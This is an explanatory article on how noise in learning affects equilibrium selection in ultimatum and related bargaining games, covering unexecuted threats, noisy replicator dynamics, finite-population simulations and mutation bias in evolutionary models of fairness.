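# Equilibrium Selection Under Noisy Learning in Bargaining Games and Multi-Agent Training

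## What is an unexecuted threat, and why does noise matter to it?

An unexecuted threat is a planned punishment that shapes behaviour although nobody carries it out, because nobody does what would trigger it. A shopkeeper who would refuse any price below ten pounds may go years without refusing anyone, because every customer offers ten. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, describes bargaining as a game with a list of players, the moves open to each, and the payoffs that follow. The players must agree on how to divide something valuable before any of them can have it. Bargaining games tend to have many stable outcomes, from even splits to very lopsided ones, and some of these depend on unexecuted threats.

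Equilibrium selection is the process by which players settle on one stable outcome when several exist. Some game theorists study which outcome fully rational players would reason their way to. Others, in a line of work that grew quickly in the 1990s, study where players end up if they learn by trial and error and keep making mistakes. These continuing mistakes, whatever their source, are called noise. Noise matters to unexecuted threats because a plan to punish does not reduce a player's payoff until someone triggers it, and noise leads people to trigger it by accident.

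### The ultimatum game

The standard example is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. In its single round, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, the pie. If the responder accepts, they divide the pie as proposed. If she rejects, both get nothing.

A responder's strategy is a plan for every offer that might arrive, including those that never do. The simplest plans set a minimum acceptable offer, below which she rejects. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. This requirement is weak, as a game in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) shows. The pie is 40 units, and offers are whole numbers from 1 to 40. Suppose the proposer offers 15 and the responder's minimum is also 15. Offering 16 would give a unit away, and offering 14 would bring rejection and a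 payoff of zero. The responder would lose 15 by raising her minimum and gain nothing by lowering it, since the offer would still be 15. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, and the same reasoning applies to every other possible offer, so the game has forty such equilibria.

In thirty-nine of them, the responder plans to do something she would regret. With a minimum of 15, she intends to reject 14, but if she were actually offered 14, rejecting it would leave her with nothing. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, and the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium to rule it out. His definition uses subgames, each of which is whatever remains of a game from some decision point onward. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the formal version, in which strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium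 if the parts that apply in each subgame are a Nash equilibrium of that subgame, even if the players never reach it.

In the ultimatum game, each offer opens a subgame in which only the responder moves, so subgame perfection requires her to accept every positive offer. The proposer expects this and offers as little as he can. With 40 units, that leaves only the equilibrium in which he offers 1 and she would accept 1. If the players divide a dollar in whole cents, a few other subgame-perfect equilibria exist, but Gale and colleagues point out that the responder gets at most one cent in all of them.

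People do not play this way. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) puts the average offer in experiments at around 40% of the pie and notes that responders often reject offers below 20%. Gale and colleagues judged in 1995 that experimenters had already replicated the pattern too often for anyone to doubt the data. This puzzle started the work on noisy learning.

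### A version with two offers

Most of the theory is easier to follow in a smaller game, the ultimatum minigame, which Napel (2002) describes in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*. The proposer makes either a high offer or a low one. The responder always accepts a high offer, so her only decision is whether to accept a low one. The payoffs are as follows, with the proposer's first.

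| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would reject a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers high | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Proposer offers low | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose proposers in a large population meet responders at random, and let *y* be the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A high offer earns the proposer 2 for certain. A low offer earns 3 with probability *y* and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3*y*. The high offer is therefore a best reply whenever *y* is at most 2/3. So if at least a third of responders would reject a low offer, every responder receives the high offer, including those who would have accepted less.

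While all proposers offer high, the responders have no reason to change, because they get 2 in either column of the table. So every state in which all proposers offer high and *y* is between 0 and 2/3 is a Nash equilibrium. These states form a continuous segment, and every one of them depends on a threat that nobody tests. Outside the segment there is one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which all proposers offer low and all responders accept.

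The length of the segment depends on how much the proposer gains from an accepted low offer. If it gave him 5 instead of 3, the high offer would be a best reply only up to *y* = 2/5, so at least three in five responders would have to be ready to reject a low offer.

The states along the segment also look identical to an observer. Everyone offers high and everyone accepts, whether no responder would take a low offer or 60% of them would. The share *y* can therefore change without anyone noticing and without affecting anyone's income. This is called drift, meaning change that noise causes where payoffs exert little or no pressure. Nothing visible happens while *y* stays below 2/3, but once drift carries it past that point, proposers earn more from low offers than from high ones.

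Gale and colleagues observe that the minigame has the same structure as Selten's Chain-Store Game, in which an established shop threatens a would-be competitor with a price war that would hurt both. The competitor who stays away corresponds to the proposer who makes a high offer.

### The trembling hand

Selten came to think that subgame perfection left some difficulties unsolved. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect", and introduced a narrower one. Every equilibrium that meets the new definition is also subgame perfect, but some subgame-perfect equilibria do not meet it. Every finite game whose players remember everything they have known and done has at least one equilibrium that meets the new definition.

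The test came to be known as trembling-hand perfection. It uses perturbed versions of the game, in which each player's hand sometimes slips, so every possible move has at least some small probability. The test keeps only the limits of these games' equilibria as the probability of a slip shrinks towards zero, as the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *The ideas of Reinhard Selten* explains.

Suppose that one proposer in a hundred in the minigame offers low by mistake. A responder who accepts everything earns 2 in ninety-nine games and 1 in the hundredth, an average of 1.99. A responder who rejects low offers earns nothing in the hundredth game, which brings the average down to 1.98. The threat therefore lowers the responder's average payoff by 0.01, which equals the rate of mistakes. An optimising responder will give up the threat to avoid even this small loss, and would do so even if the rate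 were one in a million. Once all responders have done so, a low offer earns the proposer close to 3, and the high offer no longer makes sense.

Game theorists call the plan to reject a low offer weakly dominated because it never does better than the plan to accept, and does worse whenever a low offer is made. The two plans tie when proposers make no mistakes, since low offers are then never made, but any chance of a low offer through a mistake, or tremble, makes accepting the better plan. On this reasoning, an unexecuted threat seems bound to disappear once players make even occasional mistakes.

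Responders make mistakes too. In Selten's test this makes little difference, because players who optimise respond in full to any advantage, however small. But people who learn by trial and error barely notice a difference of 0.01 between two plans. If plans spread at a speed that depends on how much better they do, the pull towards acceptance is very weak when low offers are rare. Suppose that a responder who errs is as likely to end up rejecting low offers as accepting them. Errors then move *y* towards 1/2, which is below 2/3. Proposers' mistakes therefore weaken the threat while responders' mistakes restore it, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Gale and colleagues show that the threat can last if responders are sufficiently noisier than proposers.

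There is some reason to expect responders to make more mistakes than proposers. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) gives an example with a pie of 10 euros. A responder who rejects an offer of 1 euro loses 1 euro. A proposer whose offer of 1 euro is rejected, when 2 would have been accepted, loses the 8 euros he could have kept. Both have made a mistake, but the proposer has far more reason to stop making his.

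### Where the noise comes from

Whether that difference in cost affects how often people err depends on the source of the errors, and models disagree about it.

The simplest models borrow mutation from biology. A fixed fraction of the population adopts strategies without regard to payoffs, for instance by choosing each of the forty possible offers with equal probability. Gale and colleagues interpret this as misreading, in which people who play many games with limited attention sometimes apply to one game a lesson they learned in another. Mutation keeps introducing poor strategies, and learning or natural selection keeps removing them. A strategy arises equally often however much payoff it loses, but it lasts longer if it loses less. A responder who rejects low offers in a population that seldom makes them loses so little that she can remain for a long time. These models must also specify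 which strategies mutants adopt, and that choice can matter a good deal.

A different assumption is that people take more care when more is at stake. Roger Myerson built it into the trembling hand with his concept of proper equilibrium, in which costlier mistakes are less likely. The quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey rests on a similar idea: players choose better actions more often, and errors persist but become rarer the more they cost. Gale and colleagues have a version in which the noise level of a whole population varies with the stakes:

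noise = αβ / (α + Δ)

Here Δ is the gap between the best and worst expected payoffs among a player's strategies, β is the maximum noise level, and α governs how quickly noise falls as the gap widens. In one example from the minigame, all proposers offer high, half of responders would accept a low offer, and α and β both equal 0.01. Responders earn the same whether or not they would accept a low offer, so their Δ is zero and their noise is at its maximum of 0.01. A proposer would earn 2 from a high offer and 1.5 from a low one, so his Δ is 0.5 and his noise is about 0.0002. Responders are therefore about fifty times noisier than proposers because of the difference in payoffs, not because the model assumes they are noisier.

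Noise can also be deliberate. A learning agent that always takes the action with the best record so far may never discover a better one, so designers of reinforcement-learning programs, which adjust their behaviour in response to rewards, usually make them try alternatives now and then, a practice called exploration. An agent that picks a random action at a fixed rate behaves, mathematically, much like a population with mutation; Gale and colleagues list agents who "choose to experiment with new strategies" among the cases that lead to an equation of that type. But a designer chooses the exploration rate, and may set it differently for the two sides or reduce it over time. Exploration by responders is also limited in this game, because a responder can discover that accepting a low offer beats rejecting it only if someone makes her a low offer. What she learns therefore depends on how much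 the proposers explore.

Polachek and colleagues explain that a language model's temperature setting controls how often it selects less probable units of text, and so how much its answers vary between runs. This variation resembles exploration, but it counts as exploration only if the model then learns from the results.

Noise can affect players' aspirations as well as their actions. In Napel's model, players repeat an action that met their aspirations and tend to abandon one that fell short, and the aspirations are subject to random shocks. Napel suggests causes such as the weather and last night's sleep.

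### How long is the long run?

A claim that a threat survives noise means little without a time span. Gale and colleagues distinguish four.

In the short run, people follow whatever social norm the description of the game brings to mind. Hardly anyone plays pure take-it-or-leave-it games with strangers in daily life. Turning down a poor offer in daily life can build a reputation for toughness, or may just mean that the person intends to look elsewhere. People may carry the habit of refusing poor offers into a laboratory, where neither reason applies. In the medium run, they begin to learn from the game itself. Gale and colleagues place much of the experimental evidence in the medium run, because offers often still vary in the later rounds and responders still reject some of them.

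If learning eventually settles on an equilibrium with high offers, rejections almost disappear because proposers have stopped making the low offers that provoke them. Responders must still be ready to reject low offers, though, and whether a threat can survive noise depends mostly on whether that readiness lasts while rejections are rare.

Every stable equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. The ultralong run is even longer than the long run, so there is time for an unlikely series of random shocks to move the population from one basin to another. Gale and colleagues expect the population to be at the subgame-perfect equilibrium by then, so a threat that holds in the long run may still fail in the ultralong run. They doubt that the ultralong run is very relevant to laboratory experiments, because it may take far too long to arrive,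 and the wait grows as responders become noisier relative to proposers.

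## Can a threat survive when low offers keep being made?

Gale and colleagues worked out when responders' mistakes restore the threat to reject low offers faster than proposers' mistakes weaken it. They modeled the ultimatum minigame with one equation for proposers and one for responders, each with a term for mistakes.

### Learning without mistakes

Their starting point is the replicator dynamics, a rule from biology in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let *x* be the share of proposers who offer high and, as before, *y* the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A high offer earns 2 and a low offer earns 3*y* on average, so the average proposer earns 2*x* + 3*y*(1 − *x*). A high offer beats that by (1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*). Responders who accept low offers earn 1 more than responders who reject them, but only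 when a low offer arrives, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. They beat the responders' average by (1 − *y*)(1 − *x*). Multiplying each advantage by the strategy's current share gives the rates of change, marked here with a prime:

x′ = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The share of high offers rises while *y* is below 2/3 and falls once *y* is above it. The second rate is never negative, so acceptance never declines, but its growth is proportional to the share of low offers. If proposers give up low offers before *y* reaches 2/3, acceptance stops growing and the remaining responders keep their threat to reject them.

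Which of these happens first depends on where the population starts. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that y²(1 − y)/x stays constant. If half of the proposers offer high at the start, the population ends with high offers only if fewer than a third of responders would initially accept a low one. If 30% would accept at the start, the share rises to about 50% by the time low offers have vanished and stays there. If 40% would accept at the start, high offers climb to about 77%, but *y* then passes 2/3 and the population moves to the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

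Biologists devised the replicator equations to model reproduction, so it isn't obvious why people's learning should follow them. Gale and colleagues give a reason by describing learners who calculate very little and never work out a best reply. In each short period, a few agents compare their payoff with an aspiration level that varies at random within a fixed range. An agent whose payoff falls short copies a randomly chosen member of the same population. The chance of falling short falls linearly as the payoff rises, so agents are less likely to abandon better strategies, and the replicator equations result.

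So far, however, the threat's survival has hardly been tested. Every state on the segment of high-offer equilibria, except its endpoint at *y* = 2/3, is stable only in the weak sense that the population stays nearby after a small disturbance but does not return to where it was. Low offers have also practically disappeared, so responders who would reject them face no pressure to change. Gale and colleagues therefore tested the result with a continuing supply of low offers before accepting it as an argument against subgame perfection.

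### Adding mistakes

Suppose that a fraction *p* of proposers and a fraction *r* of responders misread the game when they learn, and choose between their two strategies with equal probability. The equations become

x′ = (1 − p) x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) + p(½ − x)

y′ = (1 − r) y(1 − y)(1 − x) + r(½ − y)

The first term in each line is learning by players who read the game correctly. The second is noise, which pulls each share towards one half, more strongly the further away the share is. When nearly all proposers offer high, the noise term in the first line is close to −*p*/2, so new low offers keep appearing at a low, steady rate.

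The rest points, at which neither share changes, show whether the threat lasts. Take the proposers first, and suppose both noise rates are small, so that 1 − *p* and 1 − *r* are practically 1. With *x* close to 1, low offers appear at the rate *p*/2 and learning removes them at the rate (1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*). The two balance when

1 − x = p / (2(2 − 3y))

The main danger to the threat is that, under this formula, low offers become more common as the threat weakens, and they weaken it further. When *p* is 0.001 and half of responders would accept a low offer, about one offer in a thousand is low. If 65% would accept, the share rises to one in a hundred, because low offers are then nearly as profitable as high ones and proposers who make them are slow to stop.

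Now the responders. Learning raises acceptance at the rate *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*), and errors lower it at the rate *r*(*y* − ½). Setting these equal and putting in the expression for 1 − *x* gives the condition

r / p = y(1 − y) / ((2 − 3y)(2y − 1))

The left-hand side is the ratio of responders' noise to proposers' noise. The right-hand side matters only for *y* between 1/2 and 2/3, because below 1/2 learning and errors both push acceptance up. It is very large near both ends of that range. Just above 1/2, errors have almost no effect on *y*, so responders would have to be extremely noisy to hold it there. Just below 2/3, the right-hand side is large because low offers become very frequent. Its minimum is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, at *y* = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

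If the noise ratio is below 5.8, no value of *y* satisfies the condition. Acceptance then rises until it passes 2/3, and high offers collapse. If the ratio is above 5.8, two values satisfy it.

When the ratio is 10, the condition reduces to 59y² − 69y + 20 = 0, which has solutions at about 0.53 and 0.64. The lower solution is an attractor, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Acceptance, *y*, rises if it is below 0.53 and falls back to 0.53 if it is between the two solutions, where responders' errors outweigh learning. The upper solution is a saddle, which attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others, and in practice it acts as a tipping point. Once acceptance exceeds 0.64, low offers are common enough for learning to outpace the errors, and the threat is lost.

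With *p* at 0.001 and *r* at 0.01, about 0.12% of offers at the attractor are low, and 47% of responders would reject them, so roughly one meeting in 1,700 ends in a rejection. Being ready to reject reduces a responder's payoff by about 0.0012 per game, out of 2.

The condition depends only on the ratio of the two mistake rates, so making both kinds of mistake a thousand times rarer slows the drift a thousandfold but does not change where it leads. In Selten's trembling-hand model, by contrast, any loss is reason enough to give up the threat. In the learning model, rarer mistakes mean a smaller loss and therefore slower learning from it, but responders' own errors also become rarer at the same rate.

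The subgame-perfect equilibrium also remains an attractor at every noise ratio. Noisy responders allow the threat to last, but a population that starts with low offers and universal acceptance will stay there.

### Forty possible offers

Gale and colleagues computed the results numerically for the game with a pie of 40 units. Their model has forty possible offers and forty minimum acceptable offers, which gives eighty equations. All strategies start out equally common, and agents who err are equally likely to choose any of the forty. The table shows the offer, in units, that proposers settled on.

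| Responders' noise | Proposers' noise: 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

In each case, nearly all proposers end up making the same offer, but responders still differ in the minimum they will accept. When the offer is 9, almost all minimums are spread between 1 and 9, so rejections are very rare. Enough responders insist on exactly 9 to make a lower offer unprofitable.

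In the larger game, responders receive 9 of the 40 units (22.5%) when they are ten times as noisy as proposers, 7 when both are equally noisy, and 2 or 3 when they are a tenth as noisy. The minigame, by contrast, has no high-offer attractor until responders are more than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. In *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, van Schoor (2025) explains why the larger game can sustain high offers with less responder noise.

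A proposer who cuts his offer from 9 to 8 gains 1 unit if the responder accepts and loses 31 if she refuses, so one refusal in 32 is enough to deter him. In general, an offer of *e* lasts only if at least 1/(41 − *e*) of the responders who would accept *e* refuse anything less. Errors tend to spread these responders evenly over the *e* minimums from 1 to *e*, which would give 1/*e* of them a minimum of exactly *e*. For an offer of 7, deterrence requires a fraction of 1/34, and errors push the fraction towards 1/7. In the minigame, deterrence requires 1/3 and errors push towards 1/2, a far narrower margin. Deterrence is possible only if 1/(41 − *e*) is smaller than 1/*e*, so under uniform errors no offer above 20 can last, and even 20 would need responders who were extremely noisy compared with proposers.

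van Schoor restricts the count to responders who would accept *e* for a reason. Errors spread over all forty minimums push each one towards a share of 1/40. That is less than the 1/32 that an offer of 9 requires, so it looks as if responders' errors should undermine the offer. But responders who drift to minimums above 9 earn almost nothing, and learning quickly brings them back. Among those who stay at 9 or below, errors push the share insisting on 9 towards one ninth, or 11.1%. In a simulation with responders ten times as noisy as proposers, the share settled at 10.6%, with errors pushing it up and learning pushing it down, just as in the minigame. A further 1,300 simulations around an offer of 7 confirmed that two numbers largely determine what happens: the share of proposers offering 7 and the share of responders insisting on it, both counted among those at 7 or below. The two-offer game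 is therefore a fair guide to whether a particular offer is stable, which Gale and colleagues had assumed but not shown.

The population moves to its final offer in steps. When van Schoor ran the model with both noise rates at 0.1, proposers had settled on 9 by time 20. The share of responders insisting on 9 then shrank slowly until it no longer deterred an offer of 8, and proposers quickly switched. The same thing happened around time 570, when proposers moved from 8 to 7, where they stayed. Offers gave some warning of the first drop, because 8 began to replace 9, slowly at first, before the threat had become too weak to deter it. But for long stretches between the steps, nearly all proposers made the same offer, and the population appeared to have settled permanently.

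An experiment of ordinary length could find generous offers in a population whose threat will later fail. When Gale and colleagues stopped their calculations at the first temporary lull, the offer stood at 9 for nearly every combination of noise rates in the table and at 7 for the rest, including the combinations where it later fell to 1. By a rough measure, the average agent had often reassessed his strategy only 12 to 15 times before the lull. The early outcome reliably predicts the later one only when responders are noisier than proposers.

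### Are responders really noisier?

Everything so far treats the noise ratio as given. Gale and colleagues argue that it arises from the game itself, because responders who seldom see low offers have little at stake. In their formula for stake-dependent noise, α sets how quickly noise falls as the stakes rise, and β is its maximum. When both constants are small, responders in the minigame are so much noisier than proposers that the attractor lies close to *y* = 1/2 (about 0.505 when α and β are both 0.01).

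The 40-unit game was run with sixteen combinations of α and β, with α between 0.01 and 10 and β between 0.001 and 1. Proposers settled on offering 9 in all of them. Responders ended up between 2 and 3.5 times as noisy as proposers, far less than the fiftyfold difference in the minigame example, because a responder in the larger game can still lose a lot by making a mistake. If everyone offers 9, a responder who insists on 10 loses 9 units, whereas a proposer whose offer is too low to be accepted loses 31. The ratio of 31 to 9 is about 3.4, which is where the noise ratio settles when α is small.

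van Schoor objects that this counts the same advantage twice. The objection concerns the individual behaviour behind the equations. Suppose that agents revise their strategies from time to time by copying others, and are more likely to copy those who earn more. This produces the standard replicator equations only if the members of each population revise at a rate proportional to its average payoff. When the offer is 9, proposers earn over three times as much as responders, so they already revise over three times as often. Making responders ten times noisier on top of this has roughly the same effect as letting proposers learn more than thirty times as fast, and van Schoor doubts that so large a difference is reasonable.

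An alternative version of the dynamics removes this built-in advantage by dividing each population's learning term by its average payoff. Binmore and Samuelson had used it in 1994, and with equal noise it gave an offer of 2 instead of 7. The equal-noise result therefore depends heavily on the choice of equation. With noisier responders, the offer was 9 under both versions. In the minigame, the choice does not affect the threshold, because both sides earn 2 when offers are high and dividing both learning terms by 2 leaves the ratio at 5.8.

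The size of the difference in noise among real people is still an open question. Experiments that van Schoor reviews find that proposers adjust their behaviour faster than responders, which supports the direction of the assumed difference but not the assumed factor of ten.

### Where the population starts

Noise that favours responders can preserve an existing threat but does not create one. Gale and colleagues ran the model with stake-dependent noise from 1,600 starting points, in each of which all proposers made the same offer and all responders had the same minimum. When proposers started at 10 or more, the final offer was the responders' initial minimum if that was below 10, and 10 in nearly every other case. For example, responders who started with a minimum of 4 still received 4 at the end. When proposers started below 10, the results were more sensitive to the constants, because each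 side was adjusting to the other and a small difference in speed could determine which side conceded. Even so, the final offer was never below the smaller of the initial offer and the initial minimum.

The prediction of a generous offer therefore depends on people arriving with generous habits. Gale and colleagues think they do. The model can support an offer of about 20% even in the pure ultimatum game, where the proposer has all the power. Everyday bargaining usually divides power more evenly, so the norms people learn from it should give the responder more than that. A group that brings such norms into the laboratory starts at a point from which learning leads to an offer of 20% or more. This is plausible, but it moves part of the explanation outside the model. van Schoor similarly complains that the model can at best explain why relatively equal divisions persist, not how they came about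 in a society that did not have them.

### Payoffs, errors and learning rules that undo the result

Gale and colleagues did not want readers to remember their paper for the 20% figure, and they described several changes that alter the offer or remove the effect.

Whether the threat survives depends partly on payoffs. If an accepted low offer earns the proposer 5 instead of 3, uniform errors pull acceptance of low offers towards 50%, which is above the 40% at which high offers stop being worthwhile. Responders' noise then helps to destroy the threat, and play reaches the subgame-perfect equilibrium at any noise ratio.

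The Best Shot game shows the same thing with payoffs from actual experiments. Two players contribute to a public good, and only the larger contribution counts. In a two-choice version, the first mover gets 0.4 by contributing a lot. If he contributes little, he gets 3.7 when the second mover makes up for it and nothing when she does not. Her threat not to make up for it therefore deters him only if about 89% of second movers would carry it out. Uniform errors produce a much smaller share than that, so the model selects the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Prasnikar and Roth had found that people come close to subgame-perfect play in the Best Shot game but not in the ultimatum game, although both have very lopsided subgame-perfect equilibria. The model fits both findings without assuming a taste for fairness, which counts in its favour, though less than a prediction made in advance would have.

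The final offer also depends on how errors are distributed. In the 40-unit game, it falls below 20% if responders who err are more likely to choose minimums near zero. It rises if they favour somewhat higher minimums, but only while those minimums are realistic. When Gale and colleagues let up to 95% of erring agents on both sides choose an even split of 20, the final offer barely moved, because responders who insist on 20 earn so little that learning soon removes them. Van Schoor repeated the exercise on one side at a time, with about half of errors going to 20 and both noise rates at 0.1. The offer fell from 7 to 6 when only the responders erred this way, and rose to 9 when only the proposers did. Errors that land on 20 have little effect on the outcome, so they reduce the effective noise on whichever side makes them. The model does not specify how people choose when they err, which leaves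 it open to the objection that generous offers come from biased mutation.

The learning rule must also be gradual. The effect survives under almost any rule in which a strategy's growth is a smooth, increasing function of its payoff advantage, though the position of the attractor changes. It does not survive pure best-reply learning, in which everyone immediately switches to the strategy with the highest payoff. A responder who learns this way gives up her threat after the first stray low offer, however small the loss.

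### Finite populations

The equations describe populations so large that chance cancels out. To test what happens when it doesn't, van Schoor simulated agents who copy and err individually. Random fluctuations among proposers had little effect, because proposers who strayed from the best offer earned much less and soon returned to it. Responders who would accept the current offer all earn nearly the same, so nothing corrects a chance fall in the share who would reject anything lower. If that share falls far enough, proposers cut the offer.

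With both noise rates at 0.1, for which the equations predict 7, the size of the population made a large difference:

| Agents on each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Follows the equations closely |
| 1 million | Settles on 7, though earlier or later than predicted |
| 100,000 | Usually still at 7 at time 1,000, but falls to 6 in the end |
| 1,000 | Already at 2 by time 1,000 |

Noisier responders helped sustain high offers, but not enough in smaller populations. When responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, the offer of 9 lasted in a population of 100,000. With 10,000 agents on each side it fell as low as 5, and with 1,000 as low as 2. In simulations with 520 agents, the offer eventually reached 1. Van Schoor concludes that the high-offer attractor is too fragile to explain norms that developed over generations in communities of realistic size. This criticism is hard to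 answer for such norms, because few communities where they could have formed had close to 100,000 members on each side, and in small populations the ultralong run may not be very long. It has less force for a laboratory session, which ends long before most of these declines would have run their course.

### Learning from a few trials

*The Best Experienced Payoff Dynamic in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Lahkar and Mahanta, 2025) replaces the replicator equations with learning by sampling. An agent who reconsiders its strategy tries each one a fixed number of times, *k*, against randomly chosen opponents, and adopts the one with the higher average payoff. Ties go to the subgame-perfect choice. The noise comes from small samples rather than mutation, because a poor strategy can look good by luck when *k* is small.

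Their minigame has a pie of size *a*, larger than 2. A high offer splits it equally, and a low offer gives the responder 1 and the proposer the rest. When *a* = 4, the payoffs are the same as in Gale and colleagues' minigame.

| Trials of each strategy | Size of the pie | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | All offers low and accepted |
| 2 | 4 or less | All offers low and accepted |
| 2 | more than 4 | 53% of offers high; 69% of responders would accept a low one |
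| 3 | 6 or less | All offers low and accepted |
| 3 | more than 6 | Either all offers low and accepted, or 21% of offers high and 70% of responders willing to accept a low one |

The role of the pie is easiest to see with two trials. Suppose a responder tries rejecting low offers and meets one high offer, for an average of *a*/4. She then tries accepting low offers and meets two of them, for an average of 1. If *a* is larger than 4, rejection looks better to her, but only because she happened to meet a generous proposer while trying it. In general, a single high offer among *k* trials can mislead her this way only if *a* is larger than 2*k*. Lahkar and Mahanta report that the stable states with some high offers follow this pattern for four and five trials too.

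A larger pie has opposite effects in the two models. In the model discussed here, it favours high offers. In the noisy replicator equations, raising *a* from 4 to 10 increases the noise ratio required for the threat to survive from 5.8 to about 18. This is because the proposer has more to gain from a low offer, so a smaller share of acceptances makes it worth the risk.

The stable states that Lahkar and Mahanta find are not Nash equilibria. In the state with 53% high offers, proposers would earn more on average by making low offers, but many fail to notice. Responders also carry out their threat. Nearly half of offers are low and about three responders in ten reject them, so about 15% of all meetings end with both players getting nothing. Responders keep rejecting because they have too little experience to learn that accepting would earn them more. As the number of trials grows, their choices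 approach best replies, and for a pie of any given size the population ends up with low offers that everyone accepts.

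## Are generous offers an artefact of how mutations are drawn?

In the model of Gale and colleagues, the final offer depends partly on which strategies people adopt when they err, and the model does not explain why they adopt those strategies. This gap matters more in the model from *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013). In its simulations, average offers and minimum acceptable offers match those of real people, although proposers and responders are equally noisy. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the match comes mostly from how the simulation generates mutants.

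### A hundred players who copy success

The population has 100 members. Each has an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, both between 0 and 1, where 1 is the whole pie. In every generation, each member plays everyone else twice, once in each role. One member then dies at random and another reproduces to fill the place. A member's chance of reproducing is proportional to exp(*wπ*), where π is its average payoff and *w* is the intensity of selection. When *w* is 1, an extra 0.1 of payoff makes a member about 10% more likely to reproduce. When *w* is 0.001, the difference is 0.01%, so reproduction is almost independent of payoff.

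Death and reproduction can also represent cultural change, in which one person drops a strategy and copies someone else's. Weak selection then means that people cannot easily tell who is doing well, or that this game contributes little to their overall success.

The newcomer usually inherits its parent's strategy. With probability *u*, the mutation rate, it instead gets a new offer and a new minimum, both drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

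Rand and colleagues ran the simulation for 100 million generations at each of many combinations of *w* and *u*. Under very weak selection, the average offer and the average minimum were both close to 0.5. Stronger selection lowered both towards 0, but the minimum fell faster, so offers exceeded minimums over a wide range of settings. In experiments with people, average offers typically lie between 0.3 and 0.5 and average minimums between 0.2 and 0.35. Many combinations of *w* and *u* produced averages within both ranges. At higher mutation rates, matching the experiments required stronger selection, which kept the total randomness about the same.

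### How rejecting can pay

Besides randomness, refusing low offers also helps fair strategies in this model. Suppose Ann offers 0.3 and demands 0.3, while Bob offers 0.2 and demands 0.2. When Ann proposes, she keeps 0.7 and Bob gets 0.3. When Bob proposes, Ann refuses and both get nothing. Ann comes out ahead because Bob loses more from her refusal (0.8) than she does (0.2).

This advantage matters if mutations are so rare that the population never contains more than two strategies at once. Two members with the same strategy earn 1 each over their two games. A lone Ann among Bobs earns 0.7 and a lone Bob among Anns earns 0.3, while the rest of the population earns about 1. Ann's disadvantage is smaller, so she is more likely to take over by chance.

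A fairer strategy outearns more of its possible rivals, but by a smaller margin. Rand and colleagues calculate that when selection is very weak and mutations are rare, these two effects balance at 1/3, so the most common strategy offers 1/3 and demands at least 1/3. When mutations are very frequent, each member of the population faces every possible strategy at once, so success depends on total payoff rather than the lead over one rival. Refusing an offer then only lowers that payoff, so the most common strategy accepts anything. It offers 1/2, which is the best offer when minimum demands are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

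Between these extremes, let *M* be the population size times the mutation rate. When *M* is above 1, the most common strategy is

offer = (1 + M) / (4 + 2M)

minimum = 1 / (2 + M)

With 100 members and a mutation rate of 0.02, *M* is 2, which gives an offer of 0.375 and a minimum of 0.25. These values are close to what people do. However, the formulas hold only for very weak selection, where the most common strategy is only slightly more common than the others.

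Rand and colleagues anticipated the objection that selection always favours offering and demanding nothing, and that weak selection merely lets the averages drift upwards. They replied that the most common strategy was fair in simulations with a mutation rate of about 0.06 and *w* between about 0.03 and 0.3. This reply has some force, because uniform mutation supplies every strategy equally and so cannot by itself create a peak at a fair one. But the numerical match with human behaviour is between averages, which uniform mutation affects a great deal.

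### A test with people

The model led to the prediction that people would make higher offers if they had learned their habits where success was hard to judge, which corresponds to weak selection, or among unpredictable people, which corresponds to frequent mutation. Only the first group would also set a higher minimum for the offers they accept.

Rand and colleagues recruited 140 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a single ultimatum game over $0.40. Before learning their role, each participant stated the offer they would make and the minimum they would accept. Participants also rated, on five-point scales, how clear it is which people in their daily life are more or less successful and how accurate first impressions are. Rand and colleagues intended the second question to measure how consistently other people behave.

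Both predictions held. Participants who found success harder to judge made higher offers (P = 0.016) and set higher minimums (P = 0.029). Those who trusted first impressions less made higher offers (P = 0.031), but their minimums did not differ significantly (P = 0.568). The support is modest because these are correlations in a small sample, and a question about first impressions measures a mutation rate only very indirectly. The first result also cannot settle the dispute about mutation, since weaker selection raises offers and minimums in Akdeniz and van Veelen's version of the model too.

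### The pull of a uniform draw

When mutants' offers and minimums are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, they average 1/2, whatever the parent's strategy was. If everyone in the population has a minimum of 0.1, nine mutants in ten will have a higher one. Selection keeps offers and minimums low, so mutation keeps pushing them up. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this a bias and do not accept it as an explanation of fairness, because it would raise offers whether or not mistakes reduce proposers' payoffs more than responders'.

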